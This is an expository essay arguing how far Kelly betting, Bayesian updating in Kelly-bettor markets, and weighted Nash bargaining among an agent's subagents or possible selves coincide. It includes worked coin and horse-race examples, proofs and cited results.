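# When Kelly betting, Bayesian updating and Nash bargaining among subagents are the same

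## What are Kelly betting, Bayesian updating and Nash bargaining, and who says they are the same?

Kelly betting, which began in information theory, is a rule for deciding how much of one's money to stake on a gamble. Bayesian updating, from statistics, is a rule for shifting confidence between competing hypotheses when evidence arrives. Nash bargaining, from game theory, is a rule for choosing an outcome when several parties want different things and each can refuse. One can write all three as maximising an average logarithm, and over the past decade several researchers who study idealised agents have argued that they are one procedure. Their argument treats an agent as a collection of subagents.

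A subagent is a part of an agent modelled as having its own beliefs or goals and some share of influence over what the whole agent does. A person who wants to eat, sleep and play has subagents in this sense, and so does a forecaster who runs several incompatible statistical models at once. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) applies this idea to large language models, which learn from text by many authors with different aims.

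Such a model needs a rule for combining the subagents, because the agent has only one bankroll and performs only one action at a time. Suppose an agent consists of two subagents, A and B, and a coin is about to be flipped. A gives heads a probability of 0.6, and B gives it 0.1. Each holds half of the agent's internal currency, so their wealth shares, w_A and w_B, are both 1/2. If a stranger offers the agent an even-money bet on the coin, A would bet on heads and B on tails. The agent has to decide what to stake, what probability to announce, and, once the coin has landed, how far to trust each subagent on the next flip. It could let the more confident subagent decide, take an average, or have the two negotiate, and it would behave differently in each case.

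### Kelly betting

A state claim is a contract that pays one unit if a given state of the world occurs and nothing otherwise. Say that a claim on heads costs q, and that a bettor with wealth W thinks heads has a probability p greater than q. If the bettor spends a fraction f of the money on heads claims, wealth becomes W(1 − f + f/q) after heads and W(1 − f) after tails. A Kelly bettor chooses f to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which (leaving out the constant ln W) is

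p ln(1 − f + f/q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the Kelly fraction:

f = (p − q)/(1 − q).

At even money q is 0.5, so A stakes (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5, or 20% of its wealth, on heads. B thinks heads is overpriced, so it applies the same formula to tails and stakes (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5, or 80%.

The same bet can be described in a second way, which is more useful for comparing betting with bargaining. If A has 100 units and spends 60 on heads claims and 40 on tails claims, each at a price of 0.5, it holds 120 heads claims and 80 tails claims. It ends with 120 units on heads or 80 on tails, the same as if it had bet 20 on heads and kept the rest. A Kelly bettor can therefore divide its whole bankroll in proportion to its probabilities without looking at the prices. As Kelly (1956) wrote in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, "the gambler ignores the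 posted odds in placing his bets!" This works only if the prices of the claims add up to one. If the bookmaker takes a cut, holding both sides wastes money, and Kelly gives a longer method in which the bettor holds back some cash.

Kelly used gambling to interpret a quantity from information theory. Claude Shannon had defined the rate at which a noisy channel transmits information, but this rate had a practical meaning only for someone who could encode messages cleverly. Kelly imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries results, sometimes garbled, before the bookmaker hears them, and proved that the maximum growth rate of the gambler's capital equals Shannon's rate. If the wire is right 60% of the time on even-money bets, it transmits about 0.029 bits per bet, so the gambler's capital can grow by roughly 2% per bet.

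### Bayesian updating

Now read A and B as hypotheses about the coin, and their wealth shares as the probabilities that the agent gives them. The agent's forecast is a Bayesian mixture, the average of what the hypotheses predict weighted by their current probabilities: ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.35. When the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule gives each hypothesis a new probability

w_i′ = w_i p_i / Σ_j w_j p_j,

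where p_i is the probability that hypothesis i had given to heads. For A this is 0.30/0.35, or 6/7, and for B it is 0.05/0.35, or 1/7. The hypotheses themselves stay as they were, but the agent's forecast for the next flip rises from 0.35 to about 0.53, because it now leans towards the hypothesis that did better. Had the coin landed tails, A would have dropped to about 0.31.

### Nash bargaining

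The third procedure, Nash bargaining, is for parties who want different things. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can gain by cooperating in more than one way. His model has a set of feasible outcomes, each expressed as a utility for each party, and a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they don't agree. Nash's solution is the feasible outcome that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

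In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap small possessions without money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. By the utilities Nash lists, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, and their product, 60, is the largest possible. Maximizing the sum of the gains instead would give a slightly different answer, because Bill values the ball at 2 and Jack values it at only 1, so Bill would keep it. But the sum depends on the units, which are arbitrary. Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by ten doesn't change his preferences, yet the largest sum then comes from giving him every object except possibly the pen, while the same swap still has the largest product.

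Nash derived the product from a few conditions that a reasonable solution ought to meet. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets them out as four axioms:

- Pareto optimality: the parties never settle on an outcome if another feasible one would help somebody and hurt nobody.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they get equal payoffs.
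- Scale invariance: re-expressing one party's utility in other units, or from another zero, leaves the agreement unchanged.
- Contraction independence: if some options that the parties passed over turn out to be unavailable, the original agreement stands.

The proof for two parties starts from the point where the product of gains is largest, with units chosen so that this point is (1, 1) and disagreement is (0, 0). No feasible point can have gains that add up to more than 2, because the parties could use a lottery to mix a little of that point with (1, 1) and get a product above 1, contradicting the choice of (1, 1). The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger symmetric region bounded by the line where the gains add up to 2. Symmetry and Pareto optimality make (1, 1) the only possible solution for that region, and contraction independence makes it the solution for the original set too.

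Contraction independence is the disputed axiom. Kıbrıs notes that doubts about it led to a rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which considers the most each party could have gained. Anyone who says that betting "is" Nash bargaining accepts this axiom along with the Nash product, but discussions of subagents rarely mention the axiom.

For subagents with unequal influence the solution needs weights. The weighted Nash bargaining solution maximises

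Π_i (x_i − d_i)^(w_i),

where x_i is party i's utility, d_i its utility at the disagreement point and w_i its bargaining weight, with the weights adding up to one. Anbarci and Sun credit the weighted version to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who proposed it in 1972. It keeps every axiom except symmetry. Let two parties with weights 0.6 and 0.4 divide 100 units, with utility equal to the number of units received. If both get nothing on disagreement, they split the sum 60 to 40. If the first party could walk away with 20, the split becomes 68 to 32, because the weights now apply only to the 80 units at stake. The disagreement point can thus matter as much as the weights do, and with subagents it is often unclear what it should be. Two people who fail to agree can go home, and a subagent cannot.

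The bargaining outcome also depends on the shape of the utilities. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff rate between 0 and 1, with equal weights. If both sides' utilities are linear in the rate, they agree on 1/2. If the candidate's utility is replaced by its square root, which makes the candidate averse to risk, the rate falls to 1/3, which favours the Union.

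### The geometric expectation

The expected logarithm of a quantity is an awkward thing to picture. It is easier to think about the geometric expectation, which is the probability-weighted geometric mean. If a quantity takes the value x_s with probability p_s, then its geometric expectation is

G = Π_s x_s^(p_s) = exp(Σ_s p_s ln x_s).

The exponential function is increasing, so a choice maximizes G exactly when it maximizes the expected logarithm. G has the advantage of being in the same units as x, so the geometric expectation of a sum of money is also a sum of money.

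For subagent A, with 100 units and an even-money bet on heads, the two kinds of average give very different advice:

| Stake on heads | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Ordinary expectation | Geometric expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 120 | 80 | 104 | 102.0 |
| 50 | 150 | 50 | 110 | 96.7 |
| 100 | 200 | 0 | 120 | 0 |

The ordinary expectation rises with A's stake until A has staked everything. The geometric expectation is highest at the Kelly stake of 20, and it is zero if any outcome with positive probability leaves A with nothing.

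The weighted Nash product has the same form. It is the geometric expectation of a party's gain when the party is drawn at random with probabilities equal to the bargaining weights. Bayes' rule fits too, though less obviously, through a lemma in Kelly's paper. By this lemma, if the Y_i must add up to a fixed total, Σ X_i log Y_i is largest when each Y_i is proportional to X_i. If the X_i are the probabilities of the states and the Y_i are the money placed on each, the lemma gives Kelly's division of the bankroll. If the X_i are bargaining weights and the Y_i are shares of a divisible sum, it gives the 60–40 split. For Bayes' rule, X_i is w_i p_i, the prior probability of a hypothesis times the probability of what happened under that hypothesis, and Y_i is the hypothesis's new probability, which gives 6/7 and 1/7.

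The procedures do resemble each other, and the lemma explains why in one line. But the resemblance establishes little, because the lemma holds for any positive numbers, and the X_i are beliefs in one case and bargaining power in another. To show that two of the procedures are the same, one has to show that their weights and the things they divide correspond in some setting where both apply.

### Two ways to average beliefs

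The two subagents' forecasts show how easily a shared logarithm can mislead. Statisticians have two standard rules for merging probability distributions. The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average. For A and B it gives heads 0.35, the same as the Bayesian mixture. The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric average, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one:

P(o) = Π_i P_i(o)^(w_i) / Σ_o′ Π_i P_i(o′)^(w_i).

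Here heads gets √(0.6 × 0.1), about 0.245, and tails gets √(0.4 × 0.9), which is 0.6. Dividing 0.245 by the total of 0.845 gives heads a probability of about 0.29.

The gap widens when one subagent is nearly certain. If B lowered its probability of heads from 0.1 to 0.01, the linear pool would fall only to 0.305, while the logarithmic pool would fall to about 0.11. A subagent can veto an outcome under the logarithmic pool by giving it zero probability, but under the linear pool this only lowers the average. Lee and colleagues compare the linear pool to a random dictatorship, in which a lottery weighted by influence picks one subagent to decide. They build their own composite agents with the logarithmic pool. If each subagent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, adding up the weighted utilities and converting the total back into probabilities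 yields this pool. Many neural networks do something similar in their last layer, where adding the scores of several components and normalising amounts to logarithmic pooling.

Kelly bettors jointly produce the linear pool rather than the logarithmic one, even though each maximises an expected logarithm. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, consider a market in competitive equilibrium, where every trader buys what it most prefers within its budget at the going prices and supply equals demand. If all the traders are Kelly bettors, the price of a claim on heads is the average of their probabilities weighted by wealth, which for A and B is 0.35. The logarithm applies to each bettor's money, not to the probabilities, and the bettors' budgets determine how much each belief counts in the price.

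### Where the claim came from

Kelly did not cite Nash, and nothing in either paper suggests that the two problems are related. Kelly denied that the logarithm expressed anything about what the gambler valued. He wrote that it appears because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. Nash's paper uses utilities and does not involve repeated bets.

The link between betting and updating came first, and economists knew part of it well before anyone spoke of subagents. Beygelzimer and colleagues present their pricing formula as a simplified derivation of a result by the economist Mark Rubinstein, and prove that wealth in such a market changes according to Bayes' rule. Around 2016 Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, worked out a general version of the correspondence that covers events with a continuum of possible outcomes. Buck Shlegeris then wrote an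 informal account using a biased coin. Shlegeris thought the weakest point was the requirement that every bettor value money logarithmically, and guessed that other bettors would lose out over time.

Abram Demski approached the question through bargaining, starting from a theorem by Andrew Critch. The theorem concerns a single policy that serves several parties with different beliefs and can't be improved for one party without hurting another. Such a policy acts as though each party had a weight that changed with evidence according to Bayes' rule. Demski observed that the parties are then in effect Kelly betting with their influence, but found this strange because a self-interested party would often have no reason to bet its influence that way.

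Scott Garrabrant connected the three ideas in a 2022 sequence of essays on geometric rationality. Garrabrant derived Kelly betting from a negotiation inside a single bettor, and used Kelly bets among hypotheses to reproduce Bayesian updating. Garrabrant wrote that there is, "to a certain extent", "really only one instance of this pattern" of maximising expected logarithms. The qualification matters because that sentence combines at least three separate claims.

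One claim is that Kelly betting is equivalent to Bayesian updating. When a group of Kelly bettors bet in a market and the event occurs, their shares of the wealth change exactly as the probabilities of hypotheses would under Bayes' rule. Here the subagents disagree about the facts but share the goal of making money.

Another claim is that betting equals bargaining, and it needs only one set of beliefs. A possible self is the agent in one possible state of the world, treated as a party whose stake is that state's probability. Subagent A, taken alone, has a heads-self with a stake of 0.6 and a tails-self with a stake of 0.4. The claim is that A's Kelly bet is the weighted Nash bargain between these two selves, where the disagreement point is having no money.

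The most ambitious claim is that whenever subagents trade, the competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted Nash product, with their budgets as the bargaining weights. This is meant to hold for any good, even when probability isn't involved, such as when subagents trade hours of the day. A theorem of Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale proves this for one class of utility functions. Outside that class, the market equilibrium and the bargaining outcome can differ.

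## Why does wealth in a market of Kelly bettors move by Bayes' rule?

The equivalence of Kelly betting and Bayesian updating has a short proof, because Kelly bettors divide their money without looking at the prices.

### The proof

Let subagent i start with wealth share w_i and give state s a probability p_i(s). A claim on s costs q(s), and the prices of all the claims add up to one. If the subagent spends x_i(s) on claims on s, it gets x_i(s)/q(s) of them, which is also the money it will have if s occurs. It therefore maximises

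Σ_s p_i(s) ln(x_i(s)/q(s)), subject to Σ_s x_i(s) = w_i.

The logarithm of a quotient is a difference, so the objective splits into Σ p_i(s) ln x_i(s) minus Σ p_i(s) ln q(s). The subagent has no influence over the second sum, and the prices drop out of its decision. By Kelly's lemma, the first sum is largest when the spending is proportional to the probabilities:

x_i(s) = w_i p_i(s).

Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, reach the same rule for a Bayesian trader, who "should 'bet its beliefs.'"

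Kelly had a single gambler facing posted odds. Here the subagents' own spending sets the odds, and somebody has to supply the claims. Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi (2023), in *Condorcet Markets*, use an operator who makes no profit and no loss. For every claim on heads that the operator sells at price q, it sells a claim on tails at 1 − q, and the one unit it collects pays whichever claim wins. The subagents together spend their whole wealth of one unit, so the operator sells exactly one claim on each state. The price of that claim is whatever the subagents spend on it:

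q(s) = Σ_i w_i p_i(s).

This is the linear pool of their beliefs. When s occurs, each claim on s pays one unit, and subagent i is left with

w_i′ = w_i p_i(s)/q(s) = w_i p_i(s) / Σ_j w_j p_j(s).

The right-hand side is Bayes' rule, with starting wealth as the prior and the price as the overall probability of the evidence. The numbers below are for subagents A and B, who each start with half the money.

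| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent on heads claims | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Spent on tails claims | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Wealth if heads | 6/7 | 1/7 | 1 |
| Wealth if tails | 4/13 | 9/13 | 1 |

In practice A and B would each buy only one kind of claim. A would stake about 0.19 on heads, B would stake about 0.36 on tails, and the winner would take the pot of 0.55. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove the result for bettors who bet this way. Their proof separates bettors whose probability is above the market price from those whose probability is below it, and checks each group after each outcome. In all four cases the bettor's wealth is multiplied by p_i(s)/q(s).

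The prices are easy to find because nobody's spending depends on them. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) compares such a market to a Cobb–Douglas economy, where every buyer spends a fixed fraction of its budget on each good.

### What the subagents have to do

The algebra depends on how the market works and how the subagents behave in it, not on whether they have good reason to value money logarithmically.

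Wealth moves by Bayes' rule only if the subagents can trade a claim on every state over which they disagree. Suppose the market for a football match offers only bets on a win. Two subagents who both give the win a probability of 0.5 have nothing to trade, even if one thinks a draw far likelier than the other does. If the match is drawn, Bayes' rule favours the subagent who gave the draw the higher probability, but their wealth doesn't change. Easley and colleagues point out that the claims need not exist as separate products, because traders can build them from any assets with as many independent payoff patterns as there are states. For a coin, cash and one asset that pays more on heads than on tails are enough.

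The subagents may learn less than they bet on. Say they hold claims on the six faces of a die, and then hear only that the roll was even. If the operator redeems each even-numbered claim at q(s)/q(even), which is its fair price after the announcement, subagent i receives

Σ_(s even) [w_i p_i(s)/q(s)] × [q(s)/q(even)] = w_i p_i(even)/q(even).

This is again the Bayesian posterior, now for the coarser evidence.

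Every subagent must also be a price-taker, which means it ignores its own effect on the price. This is a reasonable approximation for a small trader in a large market, but A and B each hold half the money in theirs. If B still spends 0.05 on heads claims and 0.45 on tails claims, but A accounts for its own effect on the price, A does best by spending about 0.18 on heads claims instead of 0.30. The price of heads falls to 0.23, and if the coin lands heads, A ends up with 78% of the money instead of the 86% that Bayes' rule would give it. With few subagents, wealth therefore follows Bayes' rule only if none of them acts strategically.

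Fees also break the match with Bayes' rule. Suppose an operator charges 0.525 for a claim on either heads or tails, and two equally rich subagents give heads probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48. Neither thinks either claim is worth the price, so both keep their cash. After a hundred heads in a row their shares of wealth are still equal, but a Bayesian would favour the first by about 3,000 to 1. Fees keep subagents from betting on small disagreements, which can add up to strong evidence over many rounds.

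The subagents also must not treat the price as a sign that somebody else knows better. Their beliefs must stay fixed in this sense within a round, but they may learn from one round to the next. Blume and Easley prove that any rule for forecasting the next state from past states is equivalent to one fixed belief about whole sequences. For example, suppose a subagent gives heads a probability of (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2) before each flip. It gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. In the proof, it counts as a single hypothesis that gave that sequence 1/3 from the start.

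Subagents might also carry unsettled bets into a new round. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) extends the price formula to this case. A Kelly bettor who already owns some claims behaves as though it sold them at the current prices and divided the proceeds among the claims in proportion to its probabilities. The market value of its holdings replaces w_i in the proof and the prior in Bayes' rule. Because this value and the prices depend on each other, Beuoy solves for both together as an eigenvector of a matrix built from the bettors' probabilities and holdings.

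Bayes' rule also requires the traders to consume the same fraction of their wealth. In Blume and Easley's model, traders consume part of their wealth every period. If they all consume the same fraction, the total shrinks but the shares still follow Bayes' rule. If one trader saves more than the others, it gains share for a reason unrelated to its forecasts. Blume and Easley measure a trader's long-run prospects by the logarithm of the fraction it saves, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its beliefs from the truth. This divergence is the expected extra log loss from using the trader's probabilities instead of the true ones. For a fair coin it is 0.02 per flip for A and 0.51 for B. But if B consumes almost nothing and A consumes more than about 39% of its wealth per flip, B eventually ends up with nearly all the wealth. The same problem would arise in an agent that let its subagents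 spend their currency, for example to get their way on a decision.

### Marge and the house

So far the subagents have bet only with each other, and their total wealth has stayed at one unit. But an agent usually bets with the outside world too. Garrabrant's example shows how the two kinds of bet combine.

A and B have $100 each, and the house offers even money on either side of the coin. As Kelly bettors, A stakes $20 on heads and B stakes $80 on tails. Marge has $200 and knows nothing about coins, but she thinks A and B are equally likely to be right, so she gives heads a probability of 0.35. By the Kelly formula, she stakes 30% of her money, or $60, on tails. This equals A and B's combined net bet, which is B's $80 on tails minus A's $20 on heads.

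The coin lands heads. A now has $120, B has $20 and Marge has $140. Before the next flip Marge updates by Bayes' rule. A had given heads six times the probability that B had, so Marge now favours A by 6 to 1, which is also the ratio of A's money to B's. Marge's probability of heads becomes

6/7 × 0.6 + 1/7 × 0.1 = 37/70, or about 0.53.

At even money, Marge bets $8 on heads. A bets $24 on heads and B bets $16 on tails, so their net bet is again $8 on heads. Although Marge changes her beliefs and A and B never change theirs, her bet will match their net bet in every round.

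If everyone maximised expected money instead, Marge's bet would no longer match A and B's combined bet, even on the first flip. A would put $100 on heads and B $100 on tails, so their bets would cancel, while Marge would put all $200 on tails. It would then matter a good deal whether we treated A and B as two bettors or as one.

To see why the Kelly bets match, write r(s) for the house's price of a claim on s and W for the pair's total wealth. Subagent i ends with W w_i p_i(s)/r(s), which one can rewrite as

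[W q(s)/r(s)] × [w_i p_i(s)/q(s)].

The first bracket is the pair's new total, which is determined only by the external bet, where the pair trades with the house at 0.50 as one bettor with Marge's beliefs. The second bracket is subagent i's share of that total. Only the internal bet, where A and B trade with each other at their own price of 0.35, determines the shares.

| Outcome | Pair's total | A's share | B's share | A's money | B's money |
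|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | $140 | 6/7 | 1/7 | $120 | $20 |
| Tails | $260 | 4/13 | 9/13 | $80 | $180 |

The house's price has no effect on each bettor's share of the pair's wealth. If the house sold heads claims at 0.20, the pair would have $350 after heads, and A would still own six sevenths of it. If the house charged 0.35, which is the pair's combined probability of heads, the pair as a whole wouldn't bet, but the shares would move in the same way. An agent made of Kelly-betting subagents can therefore lose money on a flip and still learn from it, as this pair does in the original example when the coin lands heads.

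### How far the group can fall behind its best member

Bayes' rule is the right way to learn if one of the hypotheses is true and the prior is sensible. Beygelzimer and colleagues give a guarantee that requires neither. They measure a forecaster by its log loss, which in each round is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Let L be the total loss of the market price over T rounds and L_i the total loss of subagent i. Then for every subagent, and for every possible sequence of outcomes,

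L ≤ L_i + ln(1/w_i),

where w_i is the subagent's starting share.

The proof uses only the fact that money is conserved. Each round multiplies subagent i's wealth by the probability it gave to the outcome, divided by the price. After T rounds, its initial wealth w_i has grown or shrunk to w_i e^(L − L_i). Total wealth is 1, so this is at most 1. Taking logarithms gives the bound L ≤ L_i + ln(1/w_i).

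With A and B, the market's total loss can never exceed that of the better subagent by more than ln 2, or about 0.69, even if an adversary picks the outcomes. Suppose two heads come up in a row. The market gave them probabilities of 0.35 and then 37/70, for a total loss of 1.69. A gave them 0.6 both times, for a loss of 1.02. The gap is 0.67, close to the limit. A now owns 36/37 of the money, so from here on the market can lose only slightly more than A does.

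The bound also limits how much a market can lose by having many subagents. If a million subagents start equally rich, the market's total log loss can exceed the best subagent's by at most ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8. Over 10,000 rounds, that averages about 0.0014 per round. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a well-run prediction market has no "price of anarchy", the term for what a group loses because its members act selfishly.

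A subagent with a low average loss can still end up with almost no share of the market, however. Easley and colleagues show that, over any number of rounds, the logarithm of the ratio between two traders' wealth changes by exactly the difference between their total losses. If one trader's total loss exceeds another's by ln T after T rounds, the difference after 1,000 rounds averages only 0.007 per round, but the first trader's wealth relative to the second's has fallen to a thousandth of what it was at the start. They also prove that a trader keeps a lasting share of the market only if its total loss stays within a constant of every competitor's.

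### A market of a hundred bettors

Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth. Each bettor had a fixed belief, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and bet on 150 repetitions of an event whose true probability was 0.5. The price closely followed the fraction of times the event had occurred. The bettors' beliefs never changed, so the price moved only as money passed to those whose forecasts had done better.

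After 15 repetitions, the event had occurred 10 times, so the wealth of a bettor with belief p had been multiplied by a number proportional to p^10 (1 − p)^5. Normalized over beliefs from 0 to 1, this is the Beta(11, 6) distribution, the posterior of a Bayesian who starts from a uniform prior and sees 10 successes in 15 trials. Beygelzimer and colleagues plotted each bettor's wealth against its belief and found an essentially perfect fit to this distribution. The order of the successes made no difference because each bettor's wealth is a product of the same factors in any order. Since the simulated bettors follow the formula by construction, the fit mostly confirms that 100 randomly drawn beliefs are enough to approximate a continuous prior.

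The curve peaks at a belief of 2/3. A bettor with that belief would have about 3.4 times its starting money, while a bettor with the true belief, 0.5, would have only about 1.5 times. After 15 trials the richest bettors are the ones whose beliefs best fit the results, and 10 successes in 15 was a lucky run. A Bayesian would also favor beliefs near 2/3 over the true one, for the same reason, and would correct the mistake at the same speed.

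In the simulations, wealth among the Kelly bettors still moved by Bayes' rule even when some of the other traders weren't Kelly bettors. The algebra explains why. If i and j both bet their beliefs and outcome s occurs, the ratio of i's wealth to j's is multiplied by p_i(s)/p_j(s) whatever the price of s was, because the price cancels. Other traders can therefore distort the price and make the Kelly bettors as a group richer or poorer without changing the Kelly bettors' wealth relative to one another.

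### What a wealth share is worth as a credence

The proof shows that if wealth shares equal credences before the event, they equal credences after it, but it doesn't restrict what the shares were before. Blume and Easley write that "the market is a Bayesian learner", but add that there is no reason for the initial price to be correct, because the initial distribution of wealth is arbitrary. Beuoy counts this freedom as an advantage, since whoever sets up the contest can give a more credible forecaster a larger bankroll. If B starts with 99% of the money, the first price of heads is 0.105, and it takes three heads in a row before A is richer than B. Whether A should need that many heads to overtake B depends on why B had the money. A subagent that got rich by forecasting rain may know nothing about elections, so its wealth is a reasonable prior in an election market only if skill at forecasting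 rain is evidence of skill at forecasting elections.

The identity also doesn't imply that any subagent is right. If none is, the money flows in the long run to the one whose beliefs have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, and the price converges to that subagent's belief. This can make the forecast worse. Suppose the coin really lands heads 35% of the time, and A, who believes 0.6, and B, who believes 0.1, start with equal wealth. The first price is 0.35, which is correct. But A's divergence from the truth is 0.13 and B's is 0.23, so over a long enough series of flips A takes nearly everything and the price goes to 0.6. The regret bound still holds, because it compares the market only with its best single member, and here a fixed average of the two would beat both. A Bayesian who assumed from the start that the coin's chance of heads was either 0.6 or 0.1 would go wrong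 in the same way.

An outsider could exploit such a group. Easley and colleagues show that a Bayesian whose list of hypotheses leaves out the truth eventually loses all its wealth to a trader who bets the true probabilities. It also loses out to a learner that starts with no list, if the learner's average regret (its loss relative to the best fixed bet in hindsight) shrinks towards zero.

A subagent with correct beliefs may still take a while to get rich. Beuoy simulated 10,000 games between two evenly matched teams, in which the first to 100 points wins if it leads by two. Two forecasting models bet on the winner as the score changed. One correctly gave each team a 50% chance of winning each point, and the other gave one team a 53% chance. The correct model finished richer in only 55% of the games. When Beuoy changed the true chance to 53%, the model that assumed 53% finished richer in 76%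 of the games. Wealth became a better indicator of which model was correct when it carried over from one game to the next, as a Bayesian's posterior after one game becomes the prior for the next.

The weights in this market are credences about which subagent is right, so the subagents serve as rival hypotheses. If they are instead witnesses, each with a separate piece of evidence, averaging their beliefs is the wrong way to combine them. Airiau and colleagues study this case with traders who each receive an independent signal of known accuracy about which of two states holds, where both states were equally likely beforehand. When all the traders are equally wealthy Kelly bettors, the price is their average belief, and acting on it amounts to a vote in which a trader with accuracy a has weight a − 0.5. The most accurate vote uses the weight ln(a/(1 − a)) instead, which rises much faster as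 a approaches 1.

Suppose one trader has a signal for the first state that is 95% accurate, and three others have signals against it that are each 66% accurate. Their beliefs in the first state are 0.95, 0.34, 0.34 and 0.34, so the market price is just over 0.49 and a decision-maker who follows it picks the second state. Someone who saw all four signals and applied Bayes' rule would give the first state a probability of 0.72.

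## How can one agent's bets and belief updates be derived as a bargain among its possible selves?

Garrabrant derives Kelly betting from a bargain among one agent's possible selves. This requires only one set of beliefs, whereas a market needs at least two because subagents who agree about everything have nothing to trade. For example, subagent A has $100 and assigns heads a probability of 0.6. Garrabrant treats A's bet as a Nash bargain between its two possible selves. The heads-self wants A to have as much money as possible if the coin lands heads, and the tails-self wants the same for tails.

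### From the Nash product to the Kelly bet

The bargain has one party for each state s, and the party's bargaining weight is the state's probability, p(s). Its utility is x(s), the money A will have if s occurs, so each self values money linearly. If the selves fail to agree, they all get nothing. When a claim on s costs q(s) and the prices add up to one, A can afford any set of payoffs that costs its wealth W in total. The weighted Nash solution therefore maximises

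Π_s x(s)^(p(s)), subject to Σ_s q(s) x(s) = W.

A spends q(s)x(s) on each state. As in the market proof, the prices drop out once we take logarithms, and Kelly's lemma makes the spending on each state equal to W p(s). So

x(s) = W p(s)/q(s),

which is the Kelly bet. At even money A stakes its usual $20, which leaves $120 for the heads-self or $80 for the tails-self.

The algebra is short because the Nash product, with these weights, is the geometric expectation of A's money. Accepting the set-up therefore means accepting the result, so the set-up needs examining.

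Each self values money linearly, so the logarithm comes from the bargain, not from diminishing returns to money. If the selves did have diminishing returns, A might bet even less than Kelly. With utility ln(1 + x), the stake falls from $20 to about $16.70, but with utility √x it stays at $20, because the Nash product is then the square root of what it was.

The set-up also treats the coin as uncertainty about who A is. *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant, 2022) distinguishes this from ordinary uncertainty about the world. Nash bargaining uses an ordinary expectation over what might happen to each party and a geometric expectation over the parties. If A instead treated the coin as something that happens to a single party, that party would maximise expected money and stake all $100.

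The agent's bets depend on how finely it is divided into selves. Suppose three horses have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of winning, and a claim that pays $1 if a given horse wins costs $1/3. With one self per horse, an agent with $100 ends up with $150, $90 or $60. Now merge the selves for the second and third horses into one party that maximises its own expected money. This party has half the bargaining weight, so it gets $50 to bet, and it puts all of it on the second horse, the likelier of its two. The agent now ends up with $150 if either of the first two horses wins and nothing if the third does. Kelly betting therefore requires a separate self for every outcome that the bets distinguish.

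Dividing the selves more finely doesn't change the outcome. If A has one heads-self for rainy days and another for dry days, both receive the same money and their exponents still add up to 0.6. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) make the same point about moral theories in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. They consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, and let the theories bargain over what the person should do, each weighted by the person's confidence in it.

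Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also raise a difficulty that applies to the bettor. A party that cares only about its expected payoff is indifferent between a lottery and a sure payoff with the same expected value. Under Nash bargaining, a donor who would split a budget between two causes should therefore be just as happy to draw lots and give one cause everything. They doubt that many such donors would be. For A, the lottery would be to stake all $100 on heads with probability 0.6 and all $100 on tails with probability 0.4. Averaged over the draw, the heads-self gets $120 and the tails-self gets $80, exactly as under the Kelly bet, so Nash bargaining ranks the two policies equally. But the lottery leaves A broke 48% of the time, which makes the expected logarithm of A's wealth minus infinity. To exclude the lottery, one has to give each result of the draw its own self too.

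### When the bookmaker takes a cut

At fair prices the two selves are in a zero-sum game, and A could get the same result by giving the heads-self $60 and the tails-self $40 and letting each bet everything on its own state. A fee gives them something to bargain over. Suppose a winning bet earns only 95 cents for each dollar staked. Separate bets of $60 and $40 then leave A with $60 + $57 = $117 after heads, or $40 + $38 = $78 after tails.

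If A bets only on heads, it avoids paying the fee on both sides. With a stake of b dollars, it will have 100 + 0.95b after heads and 100 − b after tails. Any stake between $17.89 and $22 leaves both selves at least as well off as the separate bets did. Maximising

0.6 ln(100 + 0.95b) + 0.4 ln(100 − b)

gives b = 17/0.95, or $17.89. Kelly's own procedure for a track that takes a cut gives the same answer: the gambler holds back 0.4/(1 − 1/1.95), or 82.1%, of the money and stakes the rest. The heads-self ends up with $117, as before, and the tails-self gets $82.11 instead of $78. The whole saving goes to the tails-self.

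Only the tails-self gains from this bargain, even though the heads-self has the greater weight, because only tails money has become cheaper. A claim that pays $1 on heads costs 1/1.95, or about $0.513, and so does a claim on tails. But A can also secure $1 on tails by keeping a dollar in cash and buying one fewer heads claim, which costs 1 − 0.513, or about $0.487. At that price the tails-self's $40 buys $82.11, while the heads-self's $60 still buys $117. Both selves gain when neither side is worth backing. If A's probability of heads were 0.51, separate bets would leave $99.45 on heads or $95.55 on tails, while the Kelly bettor would not bet and would keep the $100.

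### Is zero the right disagreement point?

The fee also shows how much the result owes to the disagreement point. Suppose the selves would fall back on their separate bets if they couldn't agree, which puts the disagreement point at (117, 78). The Nash bargain then maximises

(0.95b − 17)^0.6 × (22 − b)^0.4,

and the stake is about $20.36. The heads-self gets $119.34 and the tails-self gets $79.64, so both now share in the saving.

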